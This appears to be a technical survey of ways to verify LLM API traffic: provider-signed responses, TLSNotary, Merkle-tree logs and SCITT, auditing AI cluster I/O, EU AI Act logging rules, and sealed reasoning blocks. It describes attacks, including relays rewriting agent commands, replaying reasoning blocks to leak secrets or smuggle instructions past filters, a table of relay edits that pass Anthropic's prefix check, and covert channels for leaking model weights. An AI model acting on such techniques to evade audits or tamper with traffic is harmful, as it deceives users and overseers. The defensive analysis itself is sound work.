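Luo and colleagues ran sign-c on new-api, a widely used open-source relay, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Signing, checking and encrypting added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call. Inference took a median of 17.8 seconds, so the paper puts the overhead at 0.0167%. For a one-second response, the overhead would be about 0.3%, still too little for a user to notice.

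In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, tampering by the relay redirected the agent in 74.6% of cases without sign-c and in none with it. The agent completed 80.9% of its tasks under attack and 87.2% without an attack. Some loss is expected because the shim can discard an altered response but can't recover the original.

The AgentDojo runs produced no false rejections among 694 honest responses. The true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, with 95% confidence, and at that rate an agent making several hundred calls a day would stop needlessly about once a day. The relay in these tests reordered fields and changed spacing, but it did not reassemble streams or convert between providers' formats. Routers do both constantly, so the false rejection rate in ordinary use is unknown.

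There is less evidence for AEX. Guan tested it on one computer with a simulated provider, where the median time to verify a response ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. This shows that the protocol can be implemented and takes little time to run, but not that it works with real routers.

The cryptography adds little overhead, so adoption is the larger obstacle. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that a defence will work only if it suits the incentives of users, routers and providers. It combines existing mechanisms into a stack that can be deployed in phases, each with an immediate benefit, so nobody has to wait for everyone else to adopt it. A proof of concept compatible with LiteLLM kept the router useful at what the paper calls acceptable overhead. However, the reported gain is in users' privacy, and a router that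 receives less information about its users may still be able to change a command.

### Proof without the provider's help

TLSNotary, an open-source tool from the Ethereum Foundation, lets a user prove what a server sent, even if the server doesn't support the tool. Like DECO, it brings in another party, the verifier, before the user can forge anything.

*Introducing Proxy Mode* (TLSNotary, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In the original mode, the user's computer and the verifier carry out the TLS handshake together by multi-party computation (MPC), which lets them compute a result jointly while each keeps its inputs secret. Each holds only part of the session key, so the user can't fabricate a response alone. The server receives what looks like a normal connection from the user. Afterwards the user reveals some parts of the exchange, keeps others such as the API key hidden, and proves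 in zero knowledge that the revealed text matches the encrypted traffic.

In the newer proxy mode, the user holds the whole key, but all traffic passes through the verifier, which records it in encrypted form. The verifier therefore has the real bytes before the user could forge anything. The user then proves that the key belongs to the handshake that the verifier observed. This mode is faster, but an attacker who controls the route between the verifier and the server could redirect the connection to a fake server. Some servers also block connections from data centres, where a verifier would usually run.

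The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces the proxy design to DECO and lists other tools that use it. Reclaim has an improved version. zkPass uses a proxy by default and switches to the joint handshake for servers that don't support a proxy.

In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a 1 KB request with a 2 KB response took 14.5 seconds in MPC mode and 1.6 seconds in proxy mode on a cable connection. On fibre, the times were 3.6 seconds and 1.0 second. Most of the difference comes from about 30 MB of cryptographic material that the user must upload before an MPC handshake can begin. Longer responses take longer to prove, unless the user is willing to reveal the whole response. According to TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), the user can then hand over the key for that direction of traffic, and the total time barely changes as the response grows from 1 KB to 51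 KB.

Grigor and colleagues tested the MPC mode on real model APIs, using cloud machines with very fast connections and preparing each new channel while the previous message was still in progress. A short exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds directly and 2.46 seconds with the verifier, which they call a notary. The 32nd message of a conversation took 6.61 seconds with a notary, because the client resends the whole history each time and the notary's work grows with it. The notaries they ran themselves handled at most 64 KB in each direction, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English. A coding agent that sends several source files can exceed that in one request.

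The proof in proxy mode also depends on how TLS 1.2 derives its keys, and the roadmap in PSE's *TLSNotary* lists support for TLS 1.3 as paused. If a provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, TLSNotary would no longer work with its API. The roadmap schedules a production-ready release for the second half of 2026.

In either mode, a verifier who colludes with the user can attest to a conversation that never happened. Relying on a reputable notary and waiting a few seconds is probably acceptable in a dispute over one important answer, but for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls a day, a signature from the provider would add far less overhead.

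TLSNotary could also help people who use routers, if the router cooperates. A router is in much the same position as Grigor and colleagues' host, which runs somebody else's agent and proves what the model API sent. The router could likewise prove what the provider sent without revealing its own credential. A router that tampers has good reason to refuse, so the client would have to require a proof for every response and accept the added delay.

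### When the signer lies

The main objection to all these signatures is that the signer can lie, for example by running a cheap model under an expensive model's name, and no improvement to the signature can fix this. But most of the tampering and quality loss that researchers have measured occurred at routers, relays and resellers. These can't sign as the provider, so the objection has little force against them. If a response with a valid signature turns out to be bad, the customer knows that nobody changed the signed fields after they left the provider, and knows which company to question.

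Signatures also make it harder for a provider to deny a lie. Today, a provider facing a complaint about a response can blame a router or suggest that the customer made the response up. If the provider had signed the response, it would have to claim that someone stole its key. If a leak or a lawsuit later reveals that a different model was running, the customer already has the provider's signed statement naming the wrong one. Signed responses are also better evidence in statistical tests, because the provider can't dismiss them as fakes, although it could still object that the customer chose an unrepresentative sample. Guan proposes combining receipts with such tests to find cases where a provider signed responses that don't match the behavior of the model it named.

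Responses in OpenAI's format include the model's name, so an AEX receipt covers the provider's claim about which model it ran. Under sign-c, the provider signs nothing about which model it ran. Neither scheme requires the provider to disclose a hidden system prompt, so adding one does not make its signed statement false. A provider could also sign one answer for the customer and a different one for its own records, and both signatures would be valid. Exposing this requires a shared log that both sides can check.

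### Who signs today

No major provider appears to sign its API responses as of December 2026. The best direct evidence is from April, when Liu and colleagues found that none enforced integrity between client and model. In October, Yao and colleagues still had to assume that providers would agree to register keys and sign. Customers have asked for signed responses. In *Feature request*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks for a link or signature to prove to others that OpenAI returned a particular output.

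The blogger meawoppl (2026) points out that the large labs already authenticate every incoming request and could sign their responses with standard public-key cryptography, so technology is not the obstacle. Some providers already seal the hidden reasoning they send to clients, but only the provider can check those seals. Providers may be delaying partly because a signature that anyone can check would give customers evidence to use against the provider.

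Some smaller services, such as EigenAI and OpenGradient, do sign. OpenGradient is a gateway to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and it signs a hash of each request and response inside trusted hardware. The signature comes from the gateway rather than the company that made the model, so it shows only what the gateway returned. Xie and colleagues also assume that clients can't count on providers to add anything, and they put the router inside trusted hardware.

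Proposals for a common format have reached the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft from August, describes a receipt that the issuer canonicalises and signs, and that the recipient checks with a key obtained through a separate channel. Recipients also can't currently establish whether the host that answered had the named provider's permission to do so, a related gap that a draft by Flores addresses. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and neither of these is a standard.

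## Tamper-evident logs and who must watch them

A company that signs every response can still falsify its archive by deleting a signed record or replacing it with a newly signed one. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable to anyone who kept a short value computed from an earlier version of the log, but it cannot prevent them.

The simplest design is a hash chain, like the one that links the chunks of a streamed response in AEX. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals records of agent sessions, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. But to connect an early entry in a chain of a million to the latest hash, an auditor has to recompute nearly the whole chain. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single value at the top, reduces this to a handful of steps.

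### Eight entries and one root

Suppose the agent that is fixing the failing build logs eight events: the system prompt (1), the developer's request (2), the model's command to install lodash (3), the command's output (4), a code change (5), the test results (6), the model's final answer (7) and the developer's reply (8). The log operator hashes each entry to get L1 to L8, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

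A = H(L1 ‖ L2), B = H(L3 ‖ L4), C = H(L5 ‖ L6), D = H(L7 ‖ L8)

E = H(A ‖ B), F = H(C ‖ D)

R8 = H(E ‖ F)

R8, the root, commits to all eight entries and their order. The operator signs it together with the number of entries. Real logs also label entries and inner hashes differently, for the same reason AEX labels its hashes.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator provides the entry and the hashes L4, A and F. The auditor hashes the entry to get L3, combines it with L4 to get B, combines A with B to get E, and combines E with F. The result must equal the signed R8. If someone has since changed the package name in entry 3, L3 will be different, and so will every value above it.

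A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log only added entries to an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root R6 = H(E ‖ C) when the log had six entries. The operator now sends C, D and E. The auditor checks that H(E ‖ C) gives R6 and that H(E ‖ H(C ‖ D)) gives R8. Both checks succeed only if the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had rewritten entry 3 in between, E would have changed, and no single value of E could produce both roots.

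Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, a log of a million needs 20 (640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash) and a log of a billion needs 30. Consistency proofs grow at about the same rate. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to the actions of AI agents, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof.

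All of this fails if only the operator has the old root. The operator can then rewrite entry 3, recompute the hashes above it and sign a new R8, and the resulting log will be valid.

### Certificate Transparency and split views

The largest working example of tamper-evident logging is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate authority signs a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a domain, and browsers accept certificates from many authorities. If a careless or hacked authority issues a certificate for a bank's domain to a thief, the thief can impersonate the bank, and the bank may never find out.

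Certificate Transparency makes it hard to hide a certificate that the domain owner never requested. The certificate authority submits each certificate to one or more logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate soon. Major browsers reject certificates without these timestamps. The log then adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and publishes the new signed root. Monitors, often domain owners or services they hire, check every new entry for unrequested certificates.

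A dishonest log operator can get around the monitors by keeping two trees. The thief's victim sees a tree that contains the false certificate, while the bank's monitor sees one that does not. This is called a split view, or equivocation. Each tree has valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. The only evidence is that the operator has signed two roots that cannot belong to the same log, and someone must see both roots to detect the split.

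Witnesses help prevent a log operator from showing different versions of the log to different clients. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed for a log and countersigns a new one only after checking the consistency proof between them. An honest witness therefore follows only one version of the log. If browsers or other clients require signatures from four of five witnesses, an operator with two versions of the log needs four signatures for each, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. Witnessing takes little work because witnesses never read the entries, but this also means they would countersign a log full of false certificates, so monitors are still needed to find those.

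### From certificates to agent records

In June 2026 the IETF published a standard called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which extends the same design to other kinds of records. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe it as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency. An issuer signs a statement about an item, such as a test report on a software release. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration rules, which it must also publish in the log. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

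The standard covers software supply chains, but the service can register a statement without interpreting its contents, so the statement could also be a prompt or a tool call. Many people have noticed this. On November 23, 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents, 15 of which mentioned agents in their titles. One of the 15 is only a notice that its author has abandoned the idea. The agent drafts are individual proposals, and the working group has adopted none of them.

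*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for the records themselves. A session is a list of timestamped entries, each marked as a user message, model message, tool call, tool result, reasoning or system event. The issuer signs the session and can register it with a SCITT service. In the failing build, the command to install lodash would be a tool call and npm's output a tool result. Reasoning is included only "where available", and for most commercial models the client gets at most a summary or a block it cannot read.

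Who signs a record matters more than its format. No major provider appears to sign its responses, so in practice whoever runs the agent signs the record, which shows what that party reports having received. If a router between the provider and the agent replaced lodash with a malicious package in an install command, the log would preserve the malicious command unaltered and attribute it to the model.

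*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the agent's operator issue the records and an independent custodian keep them, so that the operator cannot quietly revise its own history. A dishonest custodian could still show a regulator and a customer different versions of the log if they never compared root hashes. Emirdag writes that SCITT guarantees that two parties cannot see different versions of the same evidence, which seems too strong. The standard requires a log to support this property, but a receipt only has to contain an inclusion proof, consistency proofs are optional, and the standard does not specify how parties tell each other about changes.

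The Agent Record architecture, a draft submitted to the IETF, adds independent witnesses who countersign the root of each agent's log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead groups log entries into Merkle trees and anchors the trees on a blockchain, where everyone can look up the same value.

Monitors are harder to replace. Certificate Transparency works because certificates are public and a domain owner knows which ones it asked for. Prompts are private, and usually only the user knows what a prompt should contain. Users could still check their own entries, though in practice the client software would have to do it for them. The draft *CLL* (Checkpointed Local Log, 2026) keeps entries with the party that produced them and shares only a small signed commitment to the whole history. It does this partly for privacy and partly because registering each record centrally would be slow and expensive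 for an agent that produces thousands a day.

### False entries and missing entries

According to the SCITT standard, registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it. A wrapper can log a system prompt it never used. It can also write a record in December and date it June. The inclusion proof and the time of registration would show that the record existed by December, but the only evidence for the June date would be the wrapper's own record.

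Omission is the more serious problem, because a missing event leaves nothing to check. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all of them do. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an IETF draft about gateways that control access to data, similarly notes that a client that bypasses the gateway produces no receipt, and that the chain of existing receipts does not reveal the bypass. Checking a log also does not reveal that its end was cut off, because the remaining entries still verify.

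Sequence numbers can expose a missing log entry if the developer's client assigns them. A log operator that assigns the numbers itself can leave out an entry and number the rest without a gap. If the client numbers its own requests and request 7 is missing, the log jumps from 6 to 8. But if 7 was the last request in the session, no later entry exposes the gap. To cover that case, the client can close each session with an entry that gives the total number of requests, or begin the next session by stating the last number used.

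If both sides keep receipts, a missing ending can also be detected. If the developer holds the provider's signed receipt for the final answer and the provider's log has no entry for it, the developer can prove the omission to anyone. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a format that lets the caller add its own signature to a tool's receipt, so that neither side can later present a version the other never accepted. The format identifies the inputs and outputs without revealing them.

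A stricter rule is to refuse anything unlogged. Birkholz and colleagues advise people who rely on signed statements not to accept one without a receipt from a service they trust, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. An agent could likewise wait for a command's log receipt before running it. Leaving a command out of the log would then stop it from running instead of hiding it, but the agent would have to wait before every action.

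When both sides of an exchange would prefer to leave no record, someone else has to keep one. *Disclosure Evidence* compares the gateway's receipts with counters kept by the data source. But it concedes that one company often runs both the gateway and the data source, and can suppress the counters along with the receipts.

### Recording everything that leaves a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) extends independent recording to all traffic between an AI cluster and the outside world. The proposal anticipates international agreements that would require an operator to show that its cluster ran only the work it declared. Devices on every external cable would hash the traffic, and the auditor would keep the hashes. The operator doesn't control what gets hashed, so it cannot leave out an inconvenient exchange as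 long as there is no other path out of the building.

Neither the operator nor the auditor trusts the other's hardware. The operator worries that the auditor's device will leak the operator's secrets, and the auditor worries that the operator will hide messages in the traffic. The proposed device handles a packet as follows.

1. It overwrites header fields that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because the operator could use them to carry hidden data. The replacement values come from a coin-flip protocol. Each side's equipment commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can steer the result.
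2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most information hidden in their timing.
3. A processor that the auditor relies on hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, a component that simply divides the light, gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre. The operator can therefore confirm that only hashes go out.
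4. Equipment belonging to the operator re-times the hashes, in case the auditor's processor tries to signal through their timing. Another splitter lets the auditor's side confirm that the re-timing left the hashes unchanged.

Later, the auditor picks some hashes and asks the operator for the matching data. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and compares the results without showing the auditor the data. An auditor who checks 3,200 hashes at random has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records. Rerunning the computation could also expose a hidden system prompt added inside the cluster, because the result would not match the recorded answer unless the operator supplied that prompt too.

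Storage is affordable even under pessimistic assumptions. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that sends each token in its own message, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the auditor would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of original data. The operator's hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre.

Sending one token per message creates a privacy problem, though. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so an auditor could hash every possible message in advance and read the model's answers from a lookup table. Longer messages are safer because a message of n tokens has (2 × 10⁵)ⁿ possible combinations. Cankaya and colleagues consider a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed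 of Bitcoin-mining hardware. In a month it could make 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses, enough to try every message of up to three tokens.

Real text is much more predictable than that. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the same chip can try nearly every message of up to six tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many messages at once. Unpredictable details, such as an exact timestamp, also prevent successful guessing if the auditor doesn't know them.

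Nobody has built the device yet, and its check would miss some hidden data. Reruns of a model differ slightly from the original, so the check has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator could hide roughly 0.1 bits of data per token in them. In a fully loaded cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that comes to about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage. The scheme also needs guards or sensors to rule out hidden radios and cables, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

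### What record-keeping law requires

Existing law requires far less. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify whether logs must contain prompts, outputs or reasoning.

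*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from human oversight that never really happened, and that even a full technical log of inputs, outputs and tool calls would not capture these causes.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the company that places a high-risk system on the market to keep any logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act calls this company the provider, even if it rents the underlying model from another company.

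Articles 12 and 19 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains both articles. As of December 2026, neither duty applies, and an ordinary coding agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

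Neither article requires tamper evidence, so an ordinary database that its owner can edit at will would satisfy their wording. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate cybersecurity. A regulator might read that as a requirement to protect logs from intruders, but it would be a stretch to extend it to protecting them from the company itself.

Other rules come closer. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele compare 11 laws and standards and state that all of them require some protection against unauthorised changes to logs. The specific provisions they list come from only four:

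| Rule | Applies to | Provision listed |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | Nobody can alter logs retroactively |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for the US government | An effective chain of evidence |
| SOC 2 | Service companies that undergo this audit | Log integrity as a security control |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products with digital elements | Tamper-proof component lists and vulnerability disclosures |

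The Cyber Resilience Act's provision therefore has little to do with conversations. The other three could apply to a model service, but a company might meet them with write-once storage that it runs itself, and customers would still have to trust the company's claim that the log is complete. Zhou and colleagues reviewed seven groups of frameworks and regulations clause by clause and found that none covers service integrity from the customer's side. Technical standards may eventually fill part of this gap, and an international standard on logging for AI systems is in draft.

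### Deleting content without breaking the log

Privacy law limits what a log can keep. Prompts often contain personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to minimise such data and, in many cases, to erase it on request, which an append-only log seems to rule out.

A Merkle tree can avoid this problem because its proofs need only the hash of each entry. The operator can delete the text of entry 3 but keep its hash, L3, and the proofs for the other seven entries still work. Anyone who saved a copy of entry 3 can still hash it and show that the result matches L3. The SCITT standard likewise lets an issuer register the hash of a sensitive document and keep the document elsewhere.

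The guessing attack applies here as well. If entry 3 is a credit decision that reads either "approved" or "denied", anyone with L3 can hash both words and see which one fits. The usual fix is to add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing:

L3 = H(salt ‖ entry 3)

The operator stores the salt with the text and deletes both together. After that, nobody without a copy of the salt can check a guess at the text against the hash. To prove anything later, the user needs copies of both the text and the salt. Even a salted hash may count as personal data if it is linked to a named account, and the number and timing of someone's entries can reveal information about them without any content.

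A duty to delete also gives a dishonest operator an excuse to destroy evidence. The remaining hash at least shows that an entry existed, and the operator can log each deletion as a new entry with the date and reason. An auditor could then notice if deletions clustered around the day of an accident.

Logging only hashes from the start would avoid most of these problems but defeat much of the purpose of Article 12, since nobody can identify a risk by reading hashes. A company covered by Article 12 would need to keep readable, access-controlled logs for the required period, then delete the text and salts. A user who expects a dispute to last longer than that should save their own copies before then.

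## How providers seal hidden reasoning and bind it to its context

A log can record every message and command and still lack the model's reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide that reasoning and send the client a sealed reasoning block, an encrypted copy that the client stores and returns with its next request. Verifying that the returned block is unaltered is probably the most widely used tamper check on model traffic apart from TLS, but only the provider can do it.

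### Why the client carries a block it cannot read

When the agent sends back the output of the command to install lodash, the model works better if it can also read the reasoning behind that command. The model keeps nothing between requests, so someone has to store the reasoning.

The provider can store the reasoning itself. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a client can refer to the previous response by its identifier, and OpenAI supplies the reasoning from its own servers. Customers who switch storage off, or who have an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data, can request the reasoning in encrypted form and return it themselves. Anthropic's API sends the client a sealed block whenever the model reasons. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) add in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that having clients hold the sealed reasoning saves providers the cost of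 storing it.

Providers avoid sending the trace in plain text, though that would be simpler, because competitors could use it for distillation (training one model on another's output). Traces can also contain private data, or harmful details that the model left out of its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers choose between a summary and an empty field, and either way the full trace travels in a separate encrypted field called "signature". When the client returns this field, Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the model's context.

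### What the seal protects

No provider had described its cryptography in detail by July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues. The best outside evidence comes from Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a blog post from May 2026 by the cryptographer Matthew Green. He concluded that the blocks use authenticated encryption, which hides a text and also makes any change to it detectable:

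(C, T) = Seal(K, N, A, P)

The provider encrypts the reasoning trace P using a nonce N and a secret key K that only the provider has. Extra data A, such as the model's name or the block's format version, stays readable. This produces the encrypted text C and a tag T, a message authentication code that covers N, A and C. The block contains N, A, C and T. When the block comes back, the provider uses K to recompute the tag and decrypts C only if the result equals T.

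If a relay changes one byte of the ciphertext C under plain encryption, the server might decrypt the block to a slightly different or garbled trace and pass it to the model. Authenticated encryption prevents this because the recomputed tag no longer matches and the API rejects the request. Green got an error whenever he changed any of the encrypted data, and also when he swapped fields between two Claude blocks.

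Green found no actual signature in Anthropic's blocks, although the field is named "signature". Checking the tag requires the provider's key K, so the client can't tell a genuine block from random characters. If a relay replaces the block with junk, the client finds out only when the provider rejects a later request.

The seal doesn't cover the readable summary next to the block. A relay can rewrite the summary on its way to the user, and the unchanged block will still pass verification when the client returns it.

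The check has also rejected genuine blocks, so a rejection doesn't prove tampering. On January 23, 2026, customers who moved conversations between Anthropic's own API and the Amazon and Google clouds got errors about invalid signatures. In *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic advised them not to mix traffic between platforms until it had fixed the problem.

### Genuine blocks in the wrong conversation

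A valid tag shows that the provider made the block and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the block belongs in the conversation where it appears.

Green tested this by replaying old blocks unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted blocks out of order, in new sessions and from different accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across models, while Anthropic was stricter. He inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers. To check whether the model read replayed blocks, he had GPT-5.5 reason about a made-up social security number, then replayed the block in a session on another account. The number appeared in that session's output, although nobody had typed it there.

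Green reported the replays to both companies. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought both should fix their key management anyway, so that a block would work only in its own session and account.

Panfilov and colleagues studied the problem more widely in July and published their results in August. Blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked across sessions and users, and most also worked across models. The Claude models they tested accepted each other's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could use blocks from Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from every earlier GPT generation, and any Gemini model could use blocks from any other Gemini model. This compatibility let outsiders recover hidden reasoning, including 182 credentials from 315,320 blocks that developers had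 posted in public session logs.

Replays also threaten integrity, because an attacker can put a genuine block from one conversation into another, where it can carry instructions to the model. Neither the person running the second conversation nor any filter that scans the text for suspicious instructions can read the block.

### Anthropic's prefix check

On September 1, about three months after Green's post, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with new limits on where a block works. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes three of these limits, which the company now applies in different combinations to its newer models.

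The prefix check ties a block to everything before it: the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. If any of this changes, every block after the change fails the check.

Each block also works only with certain models. In general, reasoning can move to a newer or more capable model but not back. For example, Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse.

The third limit ties each block to the account that produced it. Only that account, or one linked to it, can use the block. Accounts in the same parent organisation are linked automatically. Anthropic introduced this limit with Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

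| Claude model | Prefix check on accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Prefix check on older accounts | Tied to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Enforced | Enforced | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Enforced | Not enforced by default | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Enforced | Not enforced by default | Yes |

*Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, an Anthropic guide from early September, exempts Mythos 5.1 from the prefix check, but newer Anthropic documentation lists it among the models that run the check.

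The consequences depend on which test a block fails. If someone has altered the block itself, the API rejects the request. If the earlier context has changed, the API also rejects the request by default, and the error message often identifies the first difference. The sender can instead ask the API to drop the failing block and all later ones, and the model then answers without that reasoning. If a block comes from the wrong model or account, the API drops it without returning an error, and only clients that send a special header receive a list of what it dropped.

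Silent drops could cause trouble for people who use routers. If the accounts in a router's pool aren't linked and the model ties blocks to accounts, the conversation loses its earlier reasoning every time the router switches accounts. The developer would see the agent forget things but wouldn't get an error, much like the customers affected by Claude Code's bug in March.

Anthropic hasn't published how the prefix check is built. Panfilov and colleagues propose hashing the preceding conversation into the tag, so that a block can't be decrypted in the wrong context. Anthropic seems to use a different method. On older accounts that use Fable 5.1, the API notes a mismatch but still passes the block to the model, so the comparison must be separate from decryption. This would explain how Anthropic can enforce the check on some accounts and not others.

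### Software that edits its own history

The prefix check relies on the earlier parts of a conversation staying the same, but a lot of agent software changes them. It inserts a reminder for one turn and deletes it on the next, rebuilds the tool list, or updates the system prompt with the current time. Many agents also use compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long. If an agent writes its own summary but keeps the most recent messages and their blocks, the check will fail because those blocks now follow the summary instead of the original messages. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the documentation, describes this as likely the most common reason that software needs to change.

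Resending the same request doesn't help. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* advises developers to remove the failing blocks or have the API drop them, and then to fix the code that changed the history. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase output tokens, because the model may have to redo its reasoning. It has added ways to make common changes without altering earlier text, such as adding a tool or system message partway through a conversation or having the API write the summary.

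A developer who deletes a password or personal data from a conversation must also remove every reasoning block after the secret first appears. Those blocks may repeat the secret, and the developer cannot read them to check.

Developers can easily miss the problem in testing. Someone who builds an agent for others probably has an older account, and Fable 5.1 and several other models don't enforce the check on those accounts. New users get errors from the first day. OpenRouter warns its customers that enforcement depends on which provider serves the request. It passes the errors on to customers and lets them decide whether to drop blocks.

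Some customers would benefit from these errors. In July, LiteLLM began moving system messages to the top of each request, and the only symptom was higher bills. Each move changed the text ahead of every earlier block, so on a model that enforces the prefix check, the next request would have failed, probably with an error naming the system prompt.

If the provider keeps the conversation on its own servers, a relay has no history to edit in transit, though it can still change each new message. On November 2, Anthropic began testing message threads, in which the client sends only its new messages and the API stores the rest. Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use, so the client still needs its own copy for any later dispute.

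### What OpenAI and Google changed

Much less is public about OpenAI and Google. Panfilov and colleagues report that by August their main results no longer worked at any of the three providers, because the companies had added mitigations after learning of the problem. But a provider can stop an attack without binding each reasoning block to its context. Panfilov and colleagues also suggest training models to refuse to reveal hidden reasoning, rejecting blocks from other models, watching for accounts that send the same block many times, and revoking individual blocks. All of these could prevent the recovery of reasoning and still let a genuine block work after someone edits the messages before it.

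In June, before the disclosure, OpenAI's guide mentioned no such check. It allowed for developers shortening parts of the conversation, and OpenAI asked them only to leave everything since the last user message unchanged. As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced an equivalent of the prefix check.

A reasoning block that isn't bound to its context lets a customer change models mid-task or shorten a conversation without losing the reasoning, which is a reason to be cautious about binding. Providers could also delete the reasoning after each turn, an option that some already offer. There would then be nothing to replay or edit, but the model would have to continue without its earlier reasoning.

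### A relay that edits turn two

Suppose the developer uses Fable 5.2 through a relay. In the first message, the developer asks the agent to fix the build, and the answer comes with block B1. The second message is "Use only packages we already have", and the answer comes with block B2. Before the third request reaches Anthropic, the relay changes the second message to "Use any packages you like".

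B1 passes the check because the system prompt, the tools and the first message are the same as before. B2 fails because the model produced it after reading the original second message. The API returns an error, so the edit never reaches the model.

This works because the relay sent inconsistent versions of the context in different requests. The next table is inferred from Anthropic's documentation, which doesn't discuss hostile relays. Nobody appears to have published a test of these cases.

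| What the relay does | What the provider finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Edits message 2 only in the third request | B2 belongs to a different message 2 | Error |
| Makes the same edit and deletes B2 | No remaining block follows the edit | Request succeeds without that reasoning |
| Edits message 2 the first time it passes and every time after | B2 matches the false message | Request succeeds |
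| Changes the model's command on its way back to the agent | Later blocks match the changed command | Request succeeds |

The relay in the second row could also switch on the option to drop failing blocks. Anthropic's reply would then list the missing reasoning, but the relay can delete that list before passing the reply to the developer. Even in the first row, the relay receives the error before the developer does, so it can remove B2, try again and show the developer only the successful answer.

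In the third row, the provider sees one consistent false conversation from the start. The developer's client resends the original message with every request, so the relay has to make the same substitution each time, which takes little more than a table of replacements. The prefix check compares what Anthropic received earlier with what it receives now, and neither has to match what the developer typed.

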